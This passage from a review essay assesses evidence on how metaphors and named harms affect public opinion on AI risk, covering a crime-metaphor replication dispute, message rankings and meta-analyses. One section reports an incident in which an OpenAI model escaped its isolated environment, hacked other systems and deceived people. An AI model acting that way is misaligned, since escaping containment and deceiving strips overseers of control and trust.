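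The evidence for the recoded effect is also weak. The gap between 34.0 and 29.6 percent has a confidence interval from about −2 to 11 points. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported a significant effect (p = 0.041), but software had selected their statistical model from many combinations of the metaphor with age, sex, party and other factors. In that model, the metaphor could affect men and women differently, and the significant result is for women. The estimate for men is almost zero, although this difference between the sexes could also be chance.

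### An experiment without the disputed policy

The second new experiment avoided the coding problem by offering only street patrols and education reform. Among its 521 participants, 61.0 percent of the beast group and 53.4 percent of the virus group chose patrols, a gap of 7.6 percentage points (d of about 0.15). This is the reply's best evidence because nobody disputes which of the two policies counts as enforcement.

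This result isn't conclusive, however. The reported p-value of 0.039 is from a test of whether more than half of all the choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08 and a confidence interval from about −1 to 16 points. Combining this gap with the recoded gap from the other 876 people gives an estimate of about 5.5 points (interval roughly 0.5 to 10.5), about half the 11-point gap in the 2013 experiments. Thibodeau and Boroditsky estimated the metaphor's effect at 5 to 7 points and the gap between Republicans and other participants at 10 to 20.

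An effect of this size also explains much of the disagreement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that Steen and colleagues' first three experiments were too small, which Steen and colleagues had already acknowledged. If the true gap is 5 points, even the fourth experiment, in which 350 people read the original report, had only about a one-in-six chance of producing a significant result. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's new experiments were also too small, because reliably detecting a 5-point gap takes well over 1,000 people in each group. They had chosen their sample sizes using the larger effects in their earlier work.

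They also criticised Steen and colleagues for combining each person's top two choices and for using a statistical method designed for continuous scores. These points probably mattered less, because Steen and colleagues had also analysed first choices alone, with a suitable method, and found no effect. No method of analysis was likely to recover the original result while neighbourhood watch was counted as enforcement.

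### Whether "problem" is a fair control

Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued that removing a metaphor makes a different text rather than a neutral one, so they rejected "Crime is a problem" as a neutral version of the report. They asked 248 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how severe different descriptions made crime seem. "Beast" averaged 80 and "virus" 78, but "problem" averaged 58. A difference between the beast and problem groups could therefore come from how serious crime sounded rather than from the metaphor.

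This is a good reason to choose a control carefully, but not to go without one. In the same survey, "horrific problem" averaged 81 for severity, so it would have been a closer match, though people found it a much more common way to describe crime than either metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky didn't use it in their experiments, which again compared only the beast with the virus. In *Foundational quandaries in Cognitive Linguistics*, Rákosi (2019) reviewed the dispute and pointed out that the new experiments did not directly test the changes that Steen and colleagues had made. The reply therefore supports a small difference between the two metaphors, but can't show what effect either has compared with plain language.

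### When opinion moves

Changes in public opinion may explain some of this. Between the 2013 experiments and the combined data from 2014, the share of people who put neighbourhood watch first rose from 16 to 26 percent. The share fell from 32 to 21 percent for welfare and jobs, and from 14 to 7 percent for longer prison sentences. Thibodeau and Boroditsky noted that the economic crisis had been at its peak when they began, and that race and policing had since become major news. People may have come to see neighbourhood watch less as a way to catch criminals and more as a way to bring residents together.

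Only 35 people rated the policies in 2011. The confidence interval around their average of 59 runs from about 50 to 68, so neighbourhood watch was barely on the enforcement side even then. The policy's wording also combines a watch programme with community outreach, and people may have disagreed from the start about which part mattered more. Opinion probably did move, but the policy was already a poor measure of support for enforcement.

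The same problem affects the claim that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement. The before-and-after scores in Steen and colleagues' first two experiments also counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, so some of the rise may reflect more support for community outreach. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reanalysed only the fourth experiment, which had no scores from before reading. Their ratings came from Americans, and Dutch participants may have understood neighbourhood watch differently.

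A large preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their coding rules and analysis plan before collecting data, would settle more of this than further reanalysis. An online atlas of replications lists only one for Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 study, the German experiment with 115 people. The atlas marks it as successful based on the paper's abstract, which doesn't mention that the result was no longer significant under the original procedure.

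A metaphor can therefore seem to have opposite effects in two different years, even if it affects people the same way in both. This could easily happen with AI. People might at first see licences for AI developers as a restraint on large companies, and later as protection for those companies against smaller rivals. A comparison with nuclear weapons that made people want more restraint could then raise support for licences in the first year and lower it in the second. To detect this, researchers would need to ask a separate group, at the time of each experiment, what they think each policy would do.

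## The case that the harm named matters more than the comparison

Campaigners who test messages about AI often compare different harms, such as job losses, danger to children and human extinction, rather than different metaphors for one harm. Several have concluded that people respond most to harms they can picture in their own lives, or that have already happened to someone. If they are right, comparing AI to a nuclear weapon or a virus matters less than choosing which harm to talk about and showing that it is real.

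Many people agree with these campaigners, but few treat AI as a priority. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argued that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, drew on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore looked for AI harms connected to something people already cared about.

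### Jobs and children at the top, extinction at the bottom

Trippenbach and colleagues had psychological reasons to expect warnings of extinction to fail. People who are thinking about their own death tend to become defensive and may dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself can feel unrealistic. And they engage more easily with dangers that relate to their own experience. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine losing a child. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

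The nuclear comparison complicates this argument. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though its subject was also mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues replied that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people knew the images of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. But if that is why the film worked, comparing AI to nuclear weapons might make the danger from AI feel less abstract too. The researchers didn't test this, though they worried that science fiction, which also gives people something to compare AI to, makes the danger look like a film plot.

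They ran their own test on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 Americans recruited online. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

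Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also scored very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk scored lowest in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

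This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), ranks messages well because people can't rate everything highly, but the ranking is only relative. In every question people had to pick a least compelling message, even if all four would have persuaded them to sign a petition, or none would. The test had no control group and didn't record whether anyone took action.

People may also be wrong about which messages would move them, but researchers can avoid having to ask by running a field experiment. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which researchers working with Extinction Rebellion UK tested whether urgent or polite Facebook advertisements better encouraged people to engage with local climate events. The experiment reached more than 350,000 users.

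Trippenbach and colleagues also concluded that a message's theme matters more than its tactic, or how it makes its point. Messages about jobs and children did well whichever tactic they used, though warnings of risk did better than appeals to consensus or storytelling. But three messages are a small sample of what someone could write about a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. People picked the other mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Some of the gaps between the other themes may therefore also come from wording.

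The tactics didn't isolate comparisons either. To find out whether the harm matters more than the comparison, researchers would have to vary both. For example, they could write about job losses and extinction, each with and without a metaphor, and compare the effects of the two changes. Other experiments vary the metaphor for AI, but this one doesn't show how much a comparison would have added to any of its themes.

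The results also cast doubt on part of the psychological explanation. If people avoid thinking about death, weapons of mass destruction should have done about as badly as extinction. Messages about children should have done badly too, since focus group participants repeatedly cited the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, as examples of the worst outcomes. The idea that people prefer concrete dangers fits the ranking better than the idea that they avoid deadly ones.

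Job loss may be less useful to campaigners than its first-place ranking suggests. People in the focus groups cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected it with politics. Many saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies which parts of the public are most receptive to messages about AI risk. Their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they weren't looking for reasons to doubt the danger. They think most other people don't respond to such warnings that way.

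### An index of willingness to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a stronger test, a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their plans in advance. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of any harm.

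Extinction came last in both tests, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one country or one method. The results differ more on which messages work. Jobs came first in the American test but scored only a little over half as much as environmental harm in the British one. Environmental harm wasn't among the six American themes, so Trippenbach and colleagues may have missed the most effective message.

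It is tempting to read the scores as saying that the environmental message moved people a lot and the extinction message hardly at all. An index like this ranks the messages, but it doesn't show how far any of them moved people. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that the scores are proportional to the effect of each message on a scale of willingness from 0 to 100. The same index could then come from very different results:

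| Harm | Index | Effect if the top message adds 20 points | Effect if the top message adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Job losses | 58 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 14 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

Talking about extinction would make a campaign much less effective in the first case, but in the second no message has much effect, so the choice between them hardly matters. The extinction message in the first case even has more effect than the environmental message in the second. Campaigners therefore need the differences in the original units, with their confidence intervals, to judge how much the choice of harm matters.

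Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, so many were willing to act, at least when a researcher put the petition in front of them. But this figure covers all the participants together, so we can't tell from it which harm produced the signatures.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This fits the view Social Change Lab had expressed nine months earlier in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), which listed anger at a significant and shared injustice as the first ingredient of a successful movement and described the grievances about AI as fragmented. The result is harder to interpret than the ranking, because researchers can't randomly assign emotions as they can texts. People who were already inclined to protest may also get angry easily.

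The news may have affected the answers too. Participants' written comments showed more anger about child safety in the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. If a week of news can change people's answers, the ranking of the harms may not last long.

Social Change Lab does this research for campaigners. In a proposal on the funding platform Manifund, it asked for $52,750 to study how to mobilise people around AI, partly through experiments on messages about different harms. It promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. In the previous 12 months it had raised about $240,000 from foundations, charities and individuals, including the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust.

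### When the danger looks real

A message about catastrophe may fail because people don't care about catastrophe, or because they don't believe it will happen. The American research firm Engagious found some evidence for the second explanation in two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups.

According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first-round script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment,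 hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and wrote that people no longer saw the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

Both scripts warned about the same kind of harm but gave different reasons to believe it. This is evidence that a danger has to look real, but it doesn't support the claim that campaigners should avoid talking about catastrophe. It also suggests that extinction might have scored higher in the two rankings if Trippenbach and colleagues and Social Change Lab had collected their data after the Hugging Face incident became widely known.

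The dial tests are much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Focus groups are usually small, and Engagious's summary doesn't include group sizes, scores or the name of a funder. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. Different groups heard them a few weeks apart, and the incident wasn't the only change. The second script also replaced the argument that AI is making people dumber with one that people responded to better, that AI is dehumanising, and it included an admission that the dangers sounded like Hollywood science fiction. Any of these changes could have made people more receptive.

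That last change also makes it hard to separate the effect of the harm from that of the comparison. After hearing about the incident, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and specific episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggested that the script's mention of science fiction had given them a familiar reference point. The real event may have made the films seem relevant, or the films may have helped people understand the event. A test that added the incident and the film references separately could distinguish between these explanations.

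Engagious recommended that the whole message begin with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, move on to the incident and then to future catastrophe, and end with specific regulations. The firm had expected that starting with present problems would make people more willing to listen to warnings about the future. This is plausible, but the summary doesn't describe a script that began with catastrophe, so there is nothing to compare this order with.

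One finding suggests that campaigners may not always need the catastrophe at all. In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks:

- government testing of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reports of dangerous incidents
- a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
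- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives liked these specific measures more than the general idea of "more regulation". So someone can reject a warning and still accept the policy it was meant to support.

### Warnings of catastrophe that did change opinions

Extinction did worse than other harms in the two rankings, but a randomised experiment suggests that warnings of catastrophe still have an effect. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student writing as Johanna assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. All three articles said that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful version discussed only the risks, the hopeful version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

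The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed and the hopeful ones. Among its readers, 9 percent rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who rated it as extremely low was a third of the control group's. This suggests that most people did not defend themselves against the message by dismissing it, although readers did find the fearful article less credible than the others.

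All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did. The hopeful and fearful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks.

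Johanna asked readers to treat these results with caution, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. The study used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain the results. The control group read no article, so comparisons with it measure the effect of each whole article. Lightspeed Grants funded the study.

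The experiment doesn't contradict the rankings, because none of the articles was about jobs or children. A warning of catastrophe could increase support for regulation and still have a smaller effect than a warning about either of those. However, the experiment does count against the stronger claim that warnings of catastrophe don't work on the general public.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares (2026), reports a similar result from a very different audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Trippenbach and colleagues had used the book's title as an example of a message most people would probably dismiss.

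Among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after the event, the average estimated probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The change was greatest among the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and the rest did not change theirs.

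This is weak evidence about the general public. The attendees chose to come to a talk with an alarming title and already rated the risk very highly when they arrived. There was no control group, and some may have given the answer the event seemed to call for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these problems, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. Still, a title that puts most people off may work well on those curious enough to listen for an hour.

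### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics raise a different objection, that warnings of extinction may draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

According to the university's account of the research, published by Neuroscience News, people who read about future catastrophes became more concerned about them but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, people were more concerned about present harms. So the experiments support part of the message testers' view, that people worry more about dangers they can already see, but not the idea that talking about extinction makes people care less about everything else.

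The result may depend on what researchers ask. People who rate their concern about each danger separately can become more worried about one without becoming less worried about another. People in a MaxDiff test have to choose between dangers, as does a campaign with thirty seconds of advertising or a parliament with time for only one AI bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the related point that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but warnings of extinction could still affect which problems institutions fund, regulate or hire experts to study.

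### Concern, policy support and action

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, the Oxford experiment measured perceived risk and support for policies, and Social Change Lab measured willingness to act. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt that a message that raises one of these will also raise the others.

The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 British adults had short conversations with AI models. Some models tried to persuade people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform or animal welfare, while the control group discussed a neutral topic with a model. The persuasion groups were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

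The researchers then compared different versions of the conversation. A version's effect on support for the petition was only weakly correlated with its effect on signatures, at 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. If changing people's minds is what makes them act, the versions that increased support most should also have produced the most signatures.

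Those correlations alone are not strong evidence that the effects are unrelated, because the first is based on only 15 versions and the second on only eight. Their 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly −0.5 to 0.55 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible.

When the researchers told the models to focus on information about the issue, people's attitudes changed by 0.20 standard deviations in the first experiment, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. Signing increased by about the same amount in both cases, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, this strategy was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures, although it still increased signing by 16 points.

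Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already had. This would explain how a message can change attitudes without increasing signatures, or the reverse. A message that convinces a sceptic that AI could cause a catastrophe may still leave that person far from signing anything. A message about a local data centre might get signatures from people who already opposed it without changing anyone's mind. Which message looks more effective would therefore depend on whether a study measures opinions or signatures.

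This applies only partly to warnings about AI. The petitions were on other causes, the messages were conversations of about seven minutes, and participants were paid for their attention. Signing a petition is also one of the easiest political acts. The researchers, who came from the British government's AI Security Institute and three universities, were studying how persuasive AI can be rather than looking for a campaign message.

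Social Change Lab found a similar gap with written messages. For *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,493 British adults to read one of five kinds of message about protest rights or an unrelated text. They used more than 30 texts for each kind, so one badly worded text would have little effect on the result for its kind. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust funded the trial.

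All five kinds of message made people more supportive of protest rights. Messages about companies using the courts to shut down protests changed attitudes to the current restrictions the most. But only messages showing that protest works led more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of parliament. The increase was 2 percentage points, and these messages had the smallest effect on attitudes.

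These messages were all about the same issue, so the difference in what people did came from how the messages presented it. This is evidence against the view that persuasion depends mostly on choosing the right harm. People may also need to believe that acting would achieve something. There is similar evidence from the Oxford experiment on AI, where readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective, and Johanna found that this belief partly explained their support for it.

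## How large the effects are across studies

Researchers have compared metaphors with plain wording dozens of times on subjects other than AI, and three meta-analyses pool the results. The tests that ranked jobs, children and extinction as messages about AI didn't make that comparison. The meta-analyses give more weight to studies that measured the effect more precisely, and one unusual sample or badly chosen policy affects the result much less than it would in a single experiment.

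*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) pooled 29 experiments from 1983 to 2000 that compared metaphorical with literal messages. Twelve were unpublished. The average effect on attitudes was r = 0.07. An effect of that size would raise support for a policy from 50 percent among people who read a literal message to 55 or 56 percent among those who read the metaphorical version. Metaphors also made the speaker seem slightly more dynamic, but not more competent or of better character.

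Van Stee's 2018 meta-analysis covered studies from 2001 to 2015 on a range of topics. It found an effect size of r = 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.12.

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled 91 studies, all on politics, with 34,783 participants. The studies were published between 2000 and 2017. Each had to use verbal messages, test healthy adults in their native language, include a group that received a non-metaphorical message, and measure a political opinion or intention, such as a policy preference or a plan to vote. When a study showed people several messages or questioned them repeatedly, Brugman and colleagues used only the first message or round of questions.

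The rule about non-metaphorical messages excluded Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 experiments, which only compared the beast metaphor with the virus metaphor. It included the four experiments by Steen and colleagues that found no effect. Burgers worked on both those experiments and the meta-analysis, but the rule is sensible for measuring what a metaphor adds to plain language.

| Meta-analysis | Effect as reported | d | Percentage points, near an even split |
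|---|---|---|---|
| Sopory and Dillard, all studies | r = 0.07 | 0.14 | 5 to 6 |
| Van Stee, all studies | r = 0.09 | 0.18 | about 7 |
| Brugman and colleagues, all studies | d = 0.11 | 0.11 | about 4 |
| Metaphorical words only | d = 0.04 | 0.04 | under 2 |
| Metaphorical concepts only | d = 0.22 | 0.22 | about 9 |

These effects are modest given metaphor's strong reputation, which comes partly from scholars who analyse political texts without measuring how readers respond. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that these text analysts typically reported strong effects in line with the metaphor, more so than researchers who measured responses. The text analysts also studied more extreme and more negative metaphors, taken from real politics, so the experimenters may have been testing weaker metaphors.

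### Single words and whole concepts

The last two rows of the table separate two meanings of "metaphorical framing". In 55 of the studies, researchers changed particular words. One of these studies compared a literal description of the euro crisis with one that used words such as "casualties" and "under fire". In the other 36 studies, the whole message was based on a comparison, whether or not its words were metaphorical. For example, news in the "game frame" treats an election as a race by reporting who is winning and who is losing, even if the article uses no racing terms.

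Brugman and colleagues suggest that the second group of studies found larger effects because the metaphor shaped the whole text, not just a few words. That is plausible, but the texts also gave readers different information. Readers of the game-frame article learn about the polls, while readers of the control article may learn about the candidates' policies. Some of the 0.22 could therefore come from the information rather than the race metaphor.

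How the researchers identified these frames adds to the doubt. They looked up each frame's name in a dictionary and counted the frame as metaphorical if the name's basic meaning was more concrete than the political topic. A "view frame" counted, because a view is something seen from a particular place, but an "ethical frame" did not. Few readers would notice a metaphor in an article just because a researcher had called its frame a view.

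A news report that calls AI competition between the United States and China an "arms race" once, and is otherwise unchanged, would belong in the category with the 0.04 effect. An article that covers AI entirely as a contest, detailing who leads in chips and by how many months, would belong in the category with the 0.22 effect, even if it never uses the word "race".

The effects also depend on whether researchers measure beliefs or attitudes. Metaphorical words had an average effect of d = 0.27 on beliefs, such as how threatening something is or who is to blame for it. Their effect on attitudes, which include policy preferences, was only 0.03, or about 1 percentage point. Metaphorical concepts had effects of 0.33 on beliefs and 0.20 on attitudes. Only 16 of the word studies measured beliefs, so the 0.27 estimate is uncertain (interval 0.06 to 0.48). Still, the word results suggest that a metaphor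 can make a danger look worse while hardly changing which laws people want.

Ten studies measured intentions and found no clear effect. None of the 91 measured what people actually did.

### How much the effect varies

An average of 4 points could mean that nearly every metaphor adds about 4 points, or that some add 20 and others backfire. To find out which, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed the same 91 effects in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. Their average was slightly higher (r = 0.070, confidence interval 0.047 to 0.094). They also calculated a prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall, which ran from −0.119 to 0.254.

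Near an even split, this means anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 20. If the effects follow a bell curve, the metaphorical message would be the less persuasive one in a little under a quarter of new cases. Researchers know the average effect fairly well, but it doesn't reliably predict how any particular metaphor will perform. A campaign can't assume that "Pandora's box", for example, will help.

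Other choices that writers face also tend to have small effects that vary between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken analysed 30 such choices, including whether to use humour or tell a story, with data from 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median effect was r = 0.10, and 18 of the 30 choices had a larger average effect than metaphor did. For 28 of the 30, the prediction interval included both gains and losses in persuasiveness.

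They warn that these figures do not prove that persuasion fails. Each figure is the difference in persuasive effect between two versions of a message, which can be close to zero even when both versions are very persuasive.

### The crime result on the same scale

In the second Addison experiment, 71 percent of the beast group and 54 percent of the virus group gave an enforcement answer. This gap converts to a d of about 0.45 if people's support for enforcement follows a bell curve and everyone above some threshold gives an enforcement answer. The beast group's average would then be 0.55 standard deviations above the threshold and the virus group's 0.10 above it, and d is the difference between the two.

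(Dividing the 17-point gap by the spread of the yes-or-no answers themselves gives about 0.35. This simpler method produced the 0.36 for the first Addison experiment, which would be 0.49 on a continuous scale. The continuous version is the fairer comparison here, because most of the pooled studies reported averages on rating scales.)

A d of 0.45 is about three times the average in Sopory and Dillard's meta-analysis and four times the average in Brugman and colleagues'. But those averages come from comparing a metaphor with literal text, while the Addison experiments compared two metaphors that suggest opposed policies. If calling crime a beast raises support for enforcement by 0.14 standard deviations and calling it a virus lowers it by 0.14, the gap between the groups is 0.28, or about 11 points. Two metaphors of ordinary strength could therefore have produced the gap that Thibodeau and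 Boroditsky found in 2013, which was the same size.

The 17-point gap is larger than this, but it comes from only 253 participants, so its confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 29 points. The combined data in their 2015 reply show a gap of about 5.5 points between the beast and virus metaphors, which implies a d of about 0.15. If each metaphor contributed half of that gap, each had a small effect of just under 3 points.

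Comparing two opposed metaphors doesn't always produce a larger gap than comparing one metaphor with plain text. If "beast" and "virus" both make crime sound more serious, and this makes readers want more police, the two effects partly cancel out when the metaphors are compared. A study that compares calling AI a weapon with calling it a tool has the same weakness, so its result could be larger or smaller than the effect of either metaphor compared with plain text.

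### Other political frames

Frames in general seem to have more influence than metaphors. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on many kinds of political framing. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, and negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small when participants saw competing frames. A medium effect is conventionally a d of around 0.5, which is equivalent to a shift of about 20 percentage points when opinion is almost evenly split.

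One explanation is that many of these frames give people something new to think about. Flusberg and colleagues argue that framing effects occur because people respond sensibly to messages that communicate different information. This fits a rough pattern in the averages, which are 0.04 for changing some words, 0.22 for building a message around a comparison, and higher for political frames in general. These averages come from different sets of studies with different control groups, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

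The 30 message choices offer some further support. Emphasising what people gain by following advice, instead of what they lose by ignoring it, barely changes the information, and across 165 studies it made almost no difference (r = 0.016). Giving people more evidence had an effect of r = 0.225, three times that of metaphor. But the largest effect, r = 0.287, was for a sales technique that adds no useful information and works by briefly confusing people before presenting the offer in a favourable light.

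If analogies persuade people mostly through the information they contain, comparing AI to nuclear weapons should persuade people mainly when they learn something new from it, such as that inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades.

### Studies that never appeared

Striking results are easier to publish than null ones, so a meta-analysis can overestimate an effect. Brugman and colleagues tried to limit this bias by including doctoral dissertations and conference papers, and then ran several checks.

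Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance. If journals reject those that don't reach it, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big ones. Two statistical tests found this pattern in the 91 studies. But trim and fill, which estimates how many studies with unfavourable results are missing, suggested that only one was, and adding it left the average effect at 0.11.

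Brugman and colleagues also found an average effect of 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 elsewhere, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.07). Newer studies tended to find slightly smaller effects, which could also be chance.

Finally, they checked for signs that researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results became significant. Such results tend to have p-values just under 0.05. Most of the significant results had much lower p-values, as a real effect would produce.

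The checks suggest that the effect exists and that 0.11 is probably too high. Small studies can find larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as researchers writing stronger texts for them. But if the unpublished work is more accurate, the average political metaphor changes opinion by about 2 percentage points. O'Keefe and Hoeken's reanalysis doesn't settle this, because they took the 91 effects as given.

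### When metaphors do better

The most encouraging result for persuading with metaphors comes from Sopory and Dillard's meta-analysis. The effect rose from r = 0.07 to r = 0.42 (a d of about 0.93, or about 36 percentage points) when the metaphor was new to people, described a familiar target, came early in the message, and stood alone without being extended. Whether a metaphor for AI could have a similar effect depends on how many of these conditions it can meet.

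Novelty is the hardest to achieve. People have heard of the AI arms race and Pandora's box many times, and the nuclear comparison has become standard. A writer can invent a fresher comparison, but it's less clear that this would change anyone's policy preferences. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) tested the effect of novelty with a fictional newspaper article that urged the United Nations to intervene in a war. Depending on the version, the article said the war could leave a whole region "trapped" (a conventional metaphor), "entangled" (a novel one) or "involved" (literal).

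In the first of the three experiments, with 331 Americans, average agreement with sending troops was 5.65 out of 7 after the conventional metaphors, 5.36 after the novel ones and 5.27 after the literal text. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The novel metaphors did make people rate the article's quality more highly than the literal text did, and people who rated it highly were more in favour of sending troops. That second link is a correlation, so it can't show that the metaphors increased support.

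Metaphors can also seem less novel within a full article. In an earlier check, people had found all five novel phrases more novel than the conventional ones, but once the phrases were part of an article, people found only two of them more novel. In *The Impact of Conventional and Novel Metaphors in News on Issue Viewpoint*, Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues likewise found that neither novel nor conventional metaphors directly affected readers' views, though metaphors made up less than 2 percent of the words in their texts. Novel metaphors may be better at making a text memorable. *Thinking by metaphor, fast and slow* describes a study in which people recalled more after reading novel metaphors that compared economic competition to motor racing.

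**A familiar target** is a condition AI now partly meets. Most people know what AI is, and many have used a chatbot. Familiarity may help because someone who knows nothing about a subject has little to connect a metaphor to. However, warnings about AI are often about systems that escape human control, and using a chatbot doesn't make that subject familiar. People who know AI well may also already have opinions about it, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky expected such people to resist. A metaphor's effect could therefore grow with familiarity at first and then shrink.

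**Position and length** are up to the writer, who can put a comparison in the headline and then drop it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's fifth experiment also suggests that an early metaphor works better, since the effect disappeared when they moved "beast" or "virus" to the end of the report. The evidence on length is less consistent. Thibodeau argued in 2016 that extended metaphors are "the home runs of persuasion", but Sopory and Dillard found the reverse, and Reijnierse's experiments with up to four metaphorical sentences were too small to decide between them. Length matters here because many arguments comparing AI to nuclear weapons go on for pages.

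A short, fresh comparison at the start of an article about everyday AI would meet all four conditions. The headline "The AI arms race" would meet two, or three if the reader knows AI well enough.

Even a message that met all four conditions would be unlikely to gain 36 points. Few of the 29 experiments can have combined all four, and an average from a handful of studies can easily be too high. Studies that met the conditions may also have differed from the rest in other ways, since the conditions weren't assigned at random. O'Keefe and Hoeken found much smaller improvements when they required at least ten studies for each condition, which they had enough data to do for 15 of the 30 message choices. Under the most favourable condition for each choice, the median effect was r = 0.13, and for 13 of the 15 the prediction interval still included both gains and losses.

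Brugman and colleagues found that metaphorical concepts had a smaller effect on topics in science and education, including climate change, than on other political topics (d = 0.11 versus 0.23). This is another reason to expect modest effects for AI. They found no such difference for metaphorical words, whose average effect was close to zero.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference between two groups, using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that support a policy, the number of people needed in each group is about

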